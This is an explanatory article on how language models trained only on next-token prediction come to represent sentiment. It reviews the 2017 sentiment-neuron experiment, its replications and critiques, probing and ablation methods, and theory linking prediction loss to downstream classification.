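# Sentiment neurons and other concepts language models learn from implicit labels in web text

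## What does it mean for a language model to learn a concept nobody labelled?

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next small piece. Developers train it on large amounts of ordinary writing and score it only on that prediction. Nobody labels which reviews are angry, which articles concern football or which claims are false. Yet researchers often find a quantity inside trained networks that closely tracks one of these properties. The best-known case is the "sentiment neuron" reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). This single number, inside a network trained on Amazon product reviews, tracked how favourable the text was.

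### Next-token prediction

Practitioners call the small pieces tokens. In most current models a token is a word or a fragment of one; in the 2017 network it was a single byte, which in English text is usually one character. After each prediction, the training procedure computes a loss of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, one eighth gives three bits, and a probability near one gives almost zero. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this stage pretraining. The network of Radford and colleagues reached an average loss of 1.12 bits per byte, compared with 8 for an even guess among the 256 possible bytes.

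Bits mean the same thing here as in file compression. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain that if a model's probabilities are fed to an arithmetic coder, which gives likelier sequences shorter codes, the length of the compressed file is almost exactly the model's total loss on the text. In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, against 32.3% for gzip. The Llama 2 figure excludes the model itself, which is much larger than the compressed file. Any regularity that saves bits can therefore be worth representing, whether it concerns spelling or the writer's mood, and whether or not people have a name for it.

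### Activations, directions and probes

As a network processes a text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post on the same experiment, describes the network's 4,096 activations as "just a vector of floats", meaning a list of decimal numbers. Each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Current models have many layers, each with its own vector, so a claim about activations has to specify the layer and the point in the text.

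A language model can represent a concept as a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, rather than in a single unit. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a toy example with three units. One network represents "singular" as (0, 1, 0), using only the second unit, and another represents it as (1.5, 7, 4), using all three. If the networks have only linear steps, they can produce identical outputs. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, which make it more likely that a concept gets its own unit but don't guarantee it. For example, Dreyer and colleagues found a unit in an image classifier that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises. Under this hypothesis, a network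 has more concepts than units, so it stores them along overlapping directions, which does little harm if few of them are active at once.

A model represents a concept linearly if position along one direction in its activations tracks the concept. The "linear representation hypothesis" is the claim that models generally represent concepts this way, though people often state it too loosely. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim that a concept is linearly represented is well defined only for a given model, location inside the model, definition of the feature and dataset.

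The usual tool for finding the direction is a probe. A researcher freezes the model, so that nothing in it changes any more, runs labelled texts through it and records the activation vector h for each. She then fits a logistic regression,

p(favourable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

choosing the weights w and the constant b so that p comes out high for the favourable texts and low for the others. The weights w are the direction. Alain and Bengio, who called such classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), were careful to add that they measure only how well a straight cut separates the classes at a given layer. The fitting procedure also leaves its mark on the result. As Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, point out, an L1 penalty on the weights drives most of them to zero and picks out a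 few specialised units, while an L2 penalty favours groups of units that work together. A probe that lands on one unit therefore owes something to the penalty as well as to the network.

### Sentiment and its test sets

Sentiment analysis is the task of judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable towards its subject. Two of the usual test sets take their labels from reviewers' own scores. IMDB, published as the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* (Maas and colleagues, 2011), has 50,000 labelled film reviews. Reviews with scores of 4 out of 10 or below are negative, those with 7 or above are positive, and those in between are excluded. The Yelp set, from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015), similarly uses star ratings to divide 598,000 reviews into two classes. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), from *Recursive Deep Models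 for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013), instead uses ratings from paid annotators. They rated 11,855 sentences from film reviews and every phrase within them, with three annotators per phrase.

Star ratings and annotators' labels measure slightly different things. A star rating gives the writer's opinion of the whole product, while the annotators recorded a reader's impression of a phrase shown out of context. Socher and colleagues noticed that many sentences could seem neutral when read that way.

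### Labels that text already carries

A reviewer who adds a star rating labels her own text, even though she isn't doing it to train a language model. An implicit label is anything in ordinary text that marks a property of nearby text in this way. Some implicit labels are printed, meaning that they appear as a separate string beside the text, like a star rating or the web address of a news story. Zhang and colleagues used printed labels to build a topic dataset, sorting Chinese news articles by their web domains. Other implicit labels are unprinted, and a reader has to infer them from the wording.

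Take an invented review:

> Bought this kettle in March. The lid stopped closing after a week and the handle gets too hot to hold. I'm sending it back. 1 out of 5 stars.

Suppose a model has processed everything up to "back." and must now predict the rating, a digit that the site always puts next. If its activations contain no information about the reviewer's opinion, and the five ratings are equally common, it gives each digit a probability of 0.2 and the loss is 2.3 bits. If they do contain that information, and the model gives the correct rating, "1", a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.3 bits. The loss on this one token falls by two bits because the model represents more or less the distinction that people call sentiment.

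Without the rating, no token in the review stands for a verdict, so the model never has to predict one. It does have to predict "sending" after "I'm", where a happier customer might have written "buying a second one". If a model that ignores the opinion gives "sending" a probability of 2%, and one that takes it into account gives 8%, the second model again saves two bits. But here a model could get much of the same benefit from a narrow association between broken lids and returned goods, without learning a general scale from bad to good. Across a whole review, the unprinted label makes many words slightly easier to predict, and its effect is mixed up with everything else that makes those words likely.

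Even a printed rating doesn't guarantee that a model learns sentiment, because counting words like "stopped" and "too hot" would predict many ratings fairly well. If the site prints the rating above the review, the model receives the digit as input and only has to learn which words tend to follow a "1". Reviews with ratings contain both an explicit label and the implicit labels in the wording, so finding out which kind the model learned from requires removing the rating strings. The IMDB files store the rating in the file name, so a probe can use only the wording of the review.

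### Decodable, used, easily elicited

Saying that a model "has learned sentiment" can mean that sentiment is decodable from its activations, that the model uses sentiment to make predictions, or that sentiment is easy to elicit from the model. People often conflate these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

Decodability is the least demanding criterion. It requires a probe that identifies the concept in texts it was not fitted on, and a baseline to compare its score with. On Yelp reviews, a classifier that Zhang and colleagues built on word counts, without a language model, got 92.2% right. A probe that reaches 92% with the same half-million training labels is therefore no evidence that the language model has learned more about sentiment than word counts reveal. SST is harder for word-count classifiers because it contains sentences such as one about a film that doesn't care about cleverness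 or wit, where positive words are used to make a complaint. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews other checks. One is to fit the same probe to a network with random weights, since a probe can decode a good deal even from random features. Hewitt and Liang proposed giving the probe arbitrary labels and subtracting its score on those from its score on the real ones, which exposes a probe that merely memorises. Their control suits properties of single words, but Belinkov finds it less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, such as sentiment.

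A probe can also decode a concept that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a certain property could not help with the task, and a probe could still learn to predict that property from the activations. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to intervene. In an ablation, they remove a unit or direction from the activations, for instance by holding it at zero, and measure how much worse the model performs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT, a model that fills in hidden words within a text instead of predicting the next word. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected its direction out of the activations, and repeated this with new probes until none could do better than always guessing the most common class. Then they had BERT fill in the hidden words using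 the altered activations. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (commonest class) | Words right, intact model | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84.4% (31.8%) | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% (59.3%) | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |

Probes could detect both properties about equally well, but BERT's word prediction depended heavily on one and hardly at all on the other, phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues removed the information at the end of the network, and they note that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2, which, unlike BERT, predicts the next token. How well a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to how much prediction worsened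 when the researchers removed the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) essential to that property.

A probe's direction can mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into component features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large sets that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

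The measured damage also depends on the test. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations. This had little effect on general text but improved performance on sentences designed to test agreement. An average over all words can hide a concept that matters for only a few of them, as sentiment probably does, since most words in a review would be there whatever the reviewer thought. Some researchers overwrite a direction instead of removing it, as Radford and colleagues did with their unit, and check whether the generated text changes. This can show that the direction steers the output, but not whether the model could manage without it. A concept can also play a part even when a probe scores poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count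 objects, some middle-layer activations influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them.

Elicitation means getting a model to apply a concept it already represents, by prompting it, probing it or finetuning it (training it further on examples of the task). A few-label test measures how easy this is by plotting performance against the number of labelled examples. A probe trained on half a million labels may find a faint direction among thousands of irrelevant ones, but a probe trained on ten will usually fail unless the direction stands out. In the 2017 experiment, 11 labelled sentences were enough to match one earlier system trained on 6,920. This score also needs a comparison, such as a word-count classifier trained on the same 11 labels, because some properties are easy to learn from any representation. Voita and Titov offer a more formal test, which Belinkov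 recommends for measuring ease of extraction. They count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a complicated probe scores worse than an equally accurate simple one. Another variant, which matters for supervising advanced systems, trains a model on plentiful but faulty labels from a weaker model and checks whether the student outperforms its supervisor, a result called weak-to-strong generalization.

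If a few labels are enough to extract a concept, that is still no evidence that next-token prediction relies on it, though the two may well go together. Lovering and colleagues found that a model's predictions were more consistent with properties that were more extractable by Voita and Titov's measure.

Salience here means how easily a concept can be read from a model or elicited from it. It has no agreed measure, and a concept that ranks as highly salient by probe accuracy may rank lower by the number of labels needed, so any claim about salience has to name its measure. Web text implies some labels very often, as with the opinions and ratings in product reviews, and others rarely or unreliably. Does a property become salient when text often implies its label?

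## What did the 2017 sentiment neuron experiment find, and did the finding hold up?

Nearly every product review implies a verdict, and Radford and colleagues chose Amazon reviews as training text with sentiment in mind. An earlier method, skip-thought vectors, trained a network on books to predict the sentences around a given sentence. When researchers reused its activations for other tasks, including classifying reviews of consumer goods, the results lagged behind those of systems trained directly on those tasks. Radford and colleagues suspected that novels have too little in common with product reviews, and that the existing networks were too small to preserve details like a writer's exact opinion. They therefore trained a large network on text that resembled the test data. They were looking for sentiment, but OpenAI's post describes the team as "very surprised" that the network had learned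 an interpretable feature.

### A month of predicting bytes

The training text came to over 38 billion bytes, from 82 million reviews that customers wrote between May 1996 and July 2014. That is about 460 bytes per review. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text in order and carries a vector of numbers forward from each step to the next. For one unit, the update after byte t is

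c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t.

Here c_t is the unit's new value, called its cell state, and g_t is a candidate value to add. The gates f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every byte. When f_t is near 1 and i_t is near 0, the unit keeps its old value, so it can hold something like "favourable so far" across hundreds of bytes. The cell states pass through a further gate and then feed both the prediction of the next byte and the gates of every unit at the next step, so what one unit holds can spread to the others. In the multiplicative version, each possible byte also transforms the carried vector differently. Radford and colleagues preferred this version because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their trial runs.

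They trained the network in one pass through the data, in stretches of 256 bytes, and carried the cell states over from each stretch to the next. Training took a million weight updates and about a month on four graphics processors. The finished network had roughly as many parameters as there were reviews, and its average loss was 1.12 bits per byte.

### Were the star ratings in the text?

If the training text included each review's star rating, the network could learn sentiment from that label instead of having to get it from the wording alone. McAuley's dataset page, *Amazon product data*, shows that each review is a record with the body in "reviewText", the star rating in "overall" and the title in "summary". Training on whole records would have included the ratings, while training on only the "reviewText" field would have left them out.

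The evidence favours the second possibility. Radford and colleagues write that their network "has only been trained on the text of product reviews", and none of the ten generated reviews in their paper contains a rating. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) retrained the same kind of network at NVIDIA on the same dataset. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, they suggest that future work could add the task of predicting a review's star rating, which they class as metadata available with the text. This suggestion would be odd if the ratings were already in the text. It isn't proof, because neither team lists the fields it used. Some reviewers also write remarks like "five stars from me", and 82 million reviews must include many of these. But the network probably never received a rating in a fixed place beside each review, so the label was mostly unprinted.

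### How the L1 penalty exposed one unit

After training, Radford and colleagues froze the network and used it to turn labelled texts into vectors. They first replaced any newlines in a text with spaces, because a newline marked the end of a review in the training data and could make the network start afresh. Then they set the cell states to zero, ran the text through to its last byte and recorded the 4,096 final cell states, squashed to lie between −1 and 1. These vectors were the input to a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Such a classifier minimises

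log loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|),

where each w is the weight on one unit and λ sets how much large weights cost.

An example with invented numbers shows why an L1 penalty favours a single unit. Suppose one unit is at +0.5 after favourable reviews and −0.5 after unfavourable ones, while a thousand others carry the same distinction more faintly, at ±0.05. To move its score by 2 in the right direction, the classifier can put a weight of 4 on the strong unit, for an L1 penalty of 4, or a weight of 0.04 on each faint unit, for a total L1 penalty of 40. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the strong unit, even though the other thousand contain the same information. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, would favour the faint units, because their total would be 1.6 and the strong unit's would be 16.

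According to OpenAI's post, the team noticed that the classifier "used surprisingly few of the learned units", looked at the weights and found one unit that was highly predictive of sentiment by itself. Radford and colleagues plotted this unit's final value for the IMDB film reviews, and the values formed two well-separated humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. A classifier with all 4,096 units got 92.88%, and a strong earlier system based on short sequences of words got 91.87%. Radford and colleagues concluded from the 0.58-point difference between the first two results that almost all the sentiment information the network retains is in that unit's value.

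The unit's value changes as the network processes a review. Words like "best" and "horrendous" shift it sharply, but it doesn't respond only to single words. In OpenAI's example, a reviewer complains that 99.8 percent of something "got lost in the film". The value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

### The label-efficiency curve and its limits

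On SST, the set of sentences from film reviews, the full classifier reached 91.8%, above the previous record of 90.2% from an ensemble of 30 models. Radford and colleagues used only the 6,920 sentence labels, not the labels that SST provides for phrases within sentences.

They then varied the number of labelled sentences and averaged over 100 runs. Eleven sentences were enough to match a convolutional network, and 232 to match the record-holding ensemble. OpenAI describes this as using 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples. The L1 penalty helped most when labels were scarcest. With 11 examples and 4,096 weights, countless combinations of units fit the labels perfectly but most are useless on new sentences, so it helps to prefer combinations that use very few units. By the few-label measure, sentiment was highly salient in this network. However, the plot compares the network only with systems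 trained on the full dataset, and it lacks the word-count baseline that would show how much of the reduction in labels came from the network.

The network's other scores were uneven, and it did better on text that resembled its training data. It beat the best earlier results on two sets of review sentences, scoring 86.9% against 83.1% for film reviews and 91.4% against 86.3% for product reviews. However, the product sentences came from Amazon and almost certainly overlapped with the training text. On MPQA, a test of whether opinions are favourable or unfavourable, it scored 88.5%, well below the best supervised system at 93.3%, though a general sense of good and bad should have helped there too. The network did worst at judging how closely related two sentences are in SICK, a dataset built on descriptions of images and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". Its scores had a correlation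 of 0.79 with human judgements, compared with 0.86 for the skip-thought vectors trained on books.

The network also did worse on finer distinctions. On the version of SST with five grades, from very negative to very positive, it scored 52.9%, just short of the record of 53.6%. Radford and colleagues found this confusing because the network had set a record on the two-way version.

On Yelp reviews, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the language model's frozen activations levelled off after about ten labelled reviews. It rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold, ending at 95.22%. A linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common word sequences, without a language model, reached 95.64%. Radford and colleagues offer three explanations. First, Yelp reviewers care about hospitality and atmosphere, which don't come up in product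 reviews. Second, a network that works byte by byte tends to represent the last few sentences of a long review at the expense of the rest. Third, a linear classifier on frozen activations can only improve so far, however many labels it gets. Higher accuracy is possible on this dataset. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) finetuned all of BERT on it and reached 96.0%.

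This flat curve is further evidence that sentiment was easy to elicit, because ten labels worked nearly as well as half a million. It also shows that there was little more to elicit. With enough labels, a model that counted word sequences did slightly better than the model pretrained for a month.

### Generating reviews with the unit fixed

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews one byte at a time. The reviews generated at +1 included one that begins "Best hammock ever!", while those at −1 included complaints about blank packages and broken products. They changed nothing else in the network, so the unit influences what the network writes.

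The effect was less consistent for negative samples. All of them contained negative sentences, but some also contained praise, including one that opens with "Great little item." before a complaint about a crib attachment. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which has over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. That would make sense if Amazon reviews are most likely to begin with praise and the other 4,095 units still make praise more likely. Alternatively, the network may have been reproducing a pattern in real complaints, which often start with something nice.

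OpenAI gave no success rate for fixing the unit's value, but Adelani and colleagues measured one on a network of the same design, based on NVIDIA's code. They generated 20 fake reviews from each of 1,000 real ones, then used a BERT classifier to judge whether each fake had the same sentiment as the original. On Amazon reviews, fixing the unit to match the original raised the share of fakes with the same sentiment from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp reviews it made no difference (71.0% without, 70.1% with). About three in ten fakes still had the wrong sentiment with the unit fixed, so OpenAI's description of the unit as "a direct dial to control the sentiment" is too strong for this network. The original network may have been easier to steer, but the ten samples OpenAI printed are too few to show that.

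A similar asymmetry appeared in music. *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment* (2021) trained a multiplicative LSTM on symbolic music (notes written as text-like symbols) and used logistic regression to find several neurons that carried sentiment. When the researchers adjusted these neurons, listeners agreed that the network could produce both positive and negative pieces, but the negative ones were more ambiguous.

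### Retrained networks grew the same kind of unit

A single network might have developed such a unit by luck. In a version of their paper submitted to the ICLR 2018 conference, Radford and colleagues report training a second network that differed only in how they parameterised the weights. Its best unit, chosen on validation data, scored 92.42% on IMDB, against 92.30% for the original unit.

Two outside teams, one of them at NVIDIA, also retrained the network. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), found a strongly predictive unit both in OpenAI's released weights and in a network they trained themselves. In their network and NVIDIA's, the unit had the opposite sign, so high values went with negative reviews. Flipping the sign of an LSTM unit and of every weight applied to it leaves the network's output unchanged. The sign is therefore arbitrary,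 and the difference doesn't count against the finding.

NVIDIA's main goal was speed. Puri and colleagues cut the training time from a month to four hours by using 128 processors, and scored about 90% to 91% on SST and 90% to 93% on IMDB in their longer runs. Along the way they tried many settings, some of which trained badly, and those failures are informative. Here are five of their runs, all with 4,096 units, arranged by how well the network predicted Amazon text:

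| Loss (bits per character) | SST accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| 1.146 | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| 1.254 | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| 1.380 | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| 1.476 | 65.4% | 67.3% |

The networks that predicted reviews badly also produced poor sentiment classifiers. A larger network, with 8,192 units, reached a loss of 1.038 and an SST accuracy of 93.8%, which beats the 2017 result. Sentiment seems to become easier to decode as prediction improves, as one would expect if knowing the reviewer's opinion helps predict the text. The table can't prove this, because a failed training run is likely to damage everything in the network. Among the successful runs, small differences in loss didn't reliably predict which had the better SST score.

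### Deleting the unit from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest tested the claim that almost all the sentiment information was in one unit and found that it was wrong. Using OpenAI's released weights, they trained classifiers on different sets of units: all 4,096, all but the sentiment neuron, and the sentiment neuron alone. Their figures for the full set differ a little from those of 2017 because they divided the texts into training and test sets themselves. MR and CR are the film and product sentences mentioned above.

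| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit barely changes the score, which rises by 0.11 points on SST and falls by 0.5 to 0.7 points on the other three datasets. The gain on SST comes to two or three sentences, because Donnelly and Roegiest tested on a fifth of the data, at most about 2,400 sentences. A gain that small doesn't support their claim that the unit can hinder a classifier.

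The last row is a bigger problem for the 2017 claim. Radford and colleagues made their comparison on IMDB, where the unit alone does nearly as well as the full set. On SST, using only the unit raises the error rate from 8.2% to 11.5%, or about 40% more mistakes. The other units therefore contain information about sentiment in short sentences that the sentiment neuron misses.

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen units and repeated this 1,000 times on SST. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Including the sentiment neuron in the draws can't explain this, because a random draw of 100 from 4,096 units contains it only about 2.4% of the time. They also found that some other single units came close to the sentiment neuron's accuracy. In another test, they removed units from the highest classifier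 weight to the lowest, and the last hundred or so still matched the sentiment neuron. This result is harder to interpret because they don't specify whether they ranked the weights by absolute value or signed value. If they used signed values, the last hundred would include the strongest indicators of one class.

The comparison with random units is a little unfair to the sentiment neuron. A classifier on 100 units has 100 weights to fit, and Donnelly and Roegiest fitted them using several thousand labelled sentences, while the sentiment neuron needs only a threshold. With 11 labels, 100 random units would probably do much worse, and the 2017 result was most impressive when labels were few. Donnelly and Roegiest did not repeat the label-efficiency curve with the unit deleted, which would show whether a classifier can learn sentiment from the other units with a few labels or needs many.

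### One word at the end

Donnelly and Roegiest also criticized the use of the final cell states to represent a whole text. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in SST, accuracy with all 4,096 units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, roughly what a classifier would get by calling every sentence positive. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. IMDB film reviews are about ten times as long, and one extra word made little difference (91.16%), but ten positive words lowered accuracy to 50.30%.

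A human reader might also hesitate over a complaint that ends in "Wonderful", and might take it for sarcasm, but she wouldn't forget the complaint. The final state is closer to the mood of the last few words. The criticism is consistent with Radford and colleagues' own description of the unit as "an online estimate of the local sentiment of the review", but it counts against reading the 91.8% as a measure of how well the network grasps a whole text.

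Donnelly and Roegiest also averaged the cell states over the whole text instead of using only the final state. Adding either word hardly affected the averaged version, whose accuracy on SST stayed at about 89%. It was less accurate than the final state on the original sentences, at 88.03%, but slightly more accurate on the longer IMDB reviews. The averaged version also spread its weight over more units, so one unit dominates partly because the activations are taken at the end of the text, and partly because of the L1 penalty. Both versions misclassified sentences that express an opinion indirectly, such as one that likens a film to the work of Orwell, Kafka and George Lucas put through a blender.

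### Nearly sufficient, but not necessary

The sentiment neuron alone does almost as well as the whole network, yet the network does as well without it. Both results are possible if the network stores the same information more than once, since any one copy is then enough. Radford and colleagues showed that the other units add little to the sentiment neuron on IMDB, and inferred that those units contain little information about sentiment. That inference is invalid, because units that duplicate the neuron's information would also add little to it. Donnelly and Roegiest showed that the sentiment neuron adds little to the other units, but they didn't conclude from this that the neuron contains little information.

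The unit is nearly sufficient for classifying reviews, falling short by less than one point on IMDB and more than three on SST, but it isn't necessary. The claim in OpenAI's post that the unit "contains almost all of the sentiment signal" is wrong if it means that little of the signal is elsewhere. The more basic claims of 2017 hold up well. A network trained only to predict the next byte of reviews learned a representation from which a linear classifier could read sentiment accurately, and other teams got the same result. Every retrained network that someone reported checking had a single unit that tracks sentiment. The few-label scores also stand, though their main weakness is the lack of a word-count baseline.

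Donnelly and Roegiest did not test whether the network itself needs the sentiment neuron. They deleted the unit from the classifier's input after the network had finished processing the text. During processing, the unit's value fed into the gates of all the other units at every byte, so some of the sentiment information in those units may have come from it. The experiment shows that other units hold copies or parallel versions of that information at the end of a text, but not whether they would if the sentiment neuron had been switched off from the start.

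Testing that would require holding the unit at a neutral value while the network runs and measuring how much worse it predicts the next byte, especially in words like "disappointed" or "recommend". Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest reported this test. The generation experiment is the closest to it, but that experiment set the unit to an extreme value.

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) ran this kind of test for grammar, setting each unit of an LSTM to zero, one at a time, while the network chose between singular and plural verbs. Removing one unit affected sentences with singular subjects, and removing another affected sentences with plural subjects, so that network did depend on particular units for grammatical number. Single units can also have large effects in recent language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in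 the Neuron Basis* (2026), changing the activation of one neuron switched a model's top answer from a state's capital to the state's name in most examples. For sentiment, researchers have since looked mostly at directions made up of many units.

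## Why does predicting the next word produce a representation of sentiment?

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why their network represented sentiment so cleanly, and they offered two guesses. The first is that sentiment is such an important part of a review that it helps a model predict the later text, which would explain why the network represents sentiment at all. The second is that the LSTM's gates, which multiply each unit's value by a separate number, may encourage the network to keep a concept in one unit instead of spreading it over many. That would explain why one unit stands out. Theorists have since developed the first idea in far more detail.

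### Sentiment as a hidden variable

Suppose every review has a sentiment S, positive or negative, which influences the reviewer's choice of words but never appears in the text itself. Statisticians call S a hidden variable. If a model received S as an extra input, its loss on the next word would fall, on average, by

I(S; next word | text so far)

bits, provided that it predicts as well as possible both with and without S. This quantity is the mutual information between the sentiment and the next word, given the text so far.

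Take an invented example in which positive reviews are five times as common as negative ones, and a review begins "This product is".

| Next word | Positive review | Negative review | Sentiment unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| "terrible" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| any other word | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted 5 to 1, and it is the best prediction a model can make without S. When a negative review continues with "terrible", S reduces the model's loss on that word by 2.1 bits, from 2.8 to 0.7. When a positive review continues with "great", S reduces the loss by only a quarter of a bit, because the prediction without S already gives praise a high probability. S increases the loss when a positive review continues with "terrible". Averaged over all the cases, S reduces the loss at this slot by 0.24 bits. The reduction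 would be 0.40 bits if positive and negative reviews were equally common.

The model never receives S, so it has to estimate S from the text. Bayes' rule gives the best estimate. The rule is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the review is positive. Odds of 5 to 1 are log-odds of ln 5 = 1.609. Each word adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in a positive review to its probability in a negative one. For "terrible" this is ln(0.05/0.60) = −2.485, which lowers the log-odds from 1.609 to −0.876 and the probability that the review is positive from 0.83 to 0.29. "Great" would have raised the probability to 0.98, and any other word would have left it unchanged.

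After n words, the log-odds are

1.609 + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ,

where e₁ is the evidence from word 1, and so on. Once the model has added a word's evidence to the total, it no longer needs that word to estimate S, because the total contains everything that the text so far reveals about S. As S has only two values, a single number is enough. An LSTM unit can easily hold this number, since its gates let it keep an old value while adding to it. If the unit loses a little of the old value at each step, older evidence fades, which would help explain why the 2017 unit followed the local mood of a review.

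A single total loses some information about the reviewer's opinion. A review with "great" followed by "terrible" has log-odds of 1.609, the same as a review with no opinion.

### Do networks keep a running total?

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues looked for such a total in four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs. They trained the networks on sentiment labels from IMDB, Yelp and SST, so these were classifiers, not language models. Then they searched for fixed points, states that barely change when the network receives no input.

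In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 of these points lay along a single curve, which ran in the direction the output layer used to classify the review. Words such as "amazing" pushed the network's state one way along the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. A push along the curve lasted about 1,000 words, while pushes in most other directions faded much sooner. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so the network could carry evidence from the first sentence to the last. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in all four kinds of network and on all three datasets.

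A simple total gives a word the same weight wherever it appears, so it gets "not terrible" wrong. The sum above can handle such phrases if each word's evidence depends on the words before it, but the network then has to adjust the evidence for context. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined this with an invented language in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" affects the next four. The trained network again held the total along a line of near-fixed points, and its state also had short-lived components associated with the two modifiers.

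Representing a concept with more than two values takes more than one number. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which summarises this line of work, reports that networks that sort texts into N classes typically track N − 1 numbers.

These experiments show that recurrent networks readily learn to keep a running total when trained to output sentiment, but not that next-word prediction leads to the same mechanism. The 2017 unit did behave similarly, shifting sharply at "best" and "horrendous".

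### Sentiment classification as sentence completion

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a good enough language model must support accurate sentiment classification. The paper treats classification as text completion. One way to classify a film review is to compare the model's probabilities for ":)" and ":(" as the next token. Because most reviews continue with an ordinary word like "The", it works better to add "This movie is" to the end and compare the probabilities of words like "good" and "boring". A linear classifier can take these next-word probabilities as inputs, multiply those of favourable words by positive weights and those of unfavourable words by negative weights, and add up the results. A positive total classifies the review as favourable, and a negative total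 as unfavourable.

The theorem uses four quantities:

- B is the largest weight, positive or negative, that the classifier may put on any word.
- τ is the classification loss that such a classifier can achieve if it has the true next-word probabilities. Saunshi and colleagues call a task "natural" if both τ and B are small.
- ε is the amount by which the language model's average prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible loss.
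- γ measures how well the model's training text covers the task. It is the largest number, up to 1, for which every text in the task is at least γ times as likely in the training text as in the task.

A linear classifier on the model's own probabilities can then achieve

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

The proof has three steps. First, errors in the model's probabilities change the classifier's score, and the classification loss grows by at most the root-mean-square of that change. Second, the mean-square change on the task's texts is at most 1/γ times the mean-square change on the training text. Third, the squared change for each text is at most 2B² times the model's excess prediction loss on it. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two sets of probabilities can differ when the excess loss is small.

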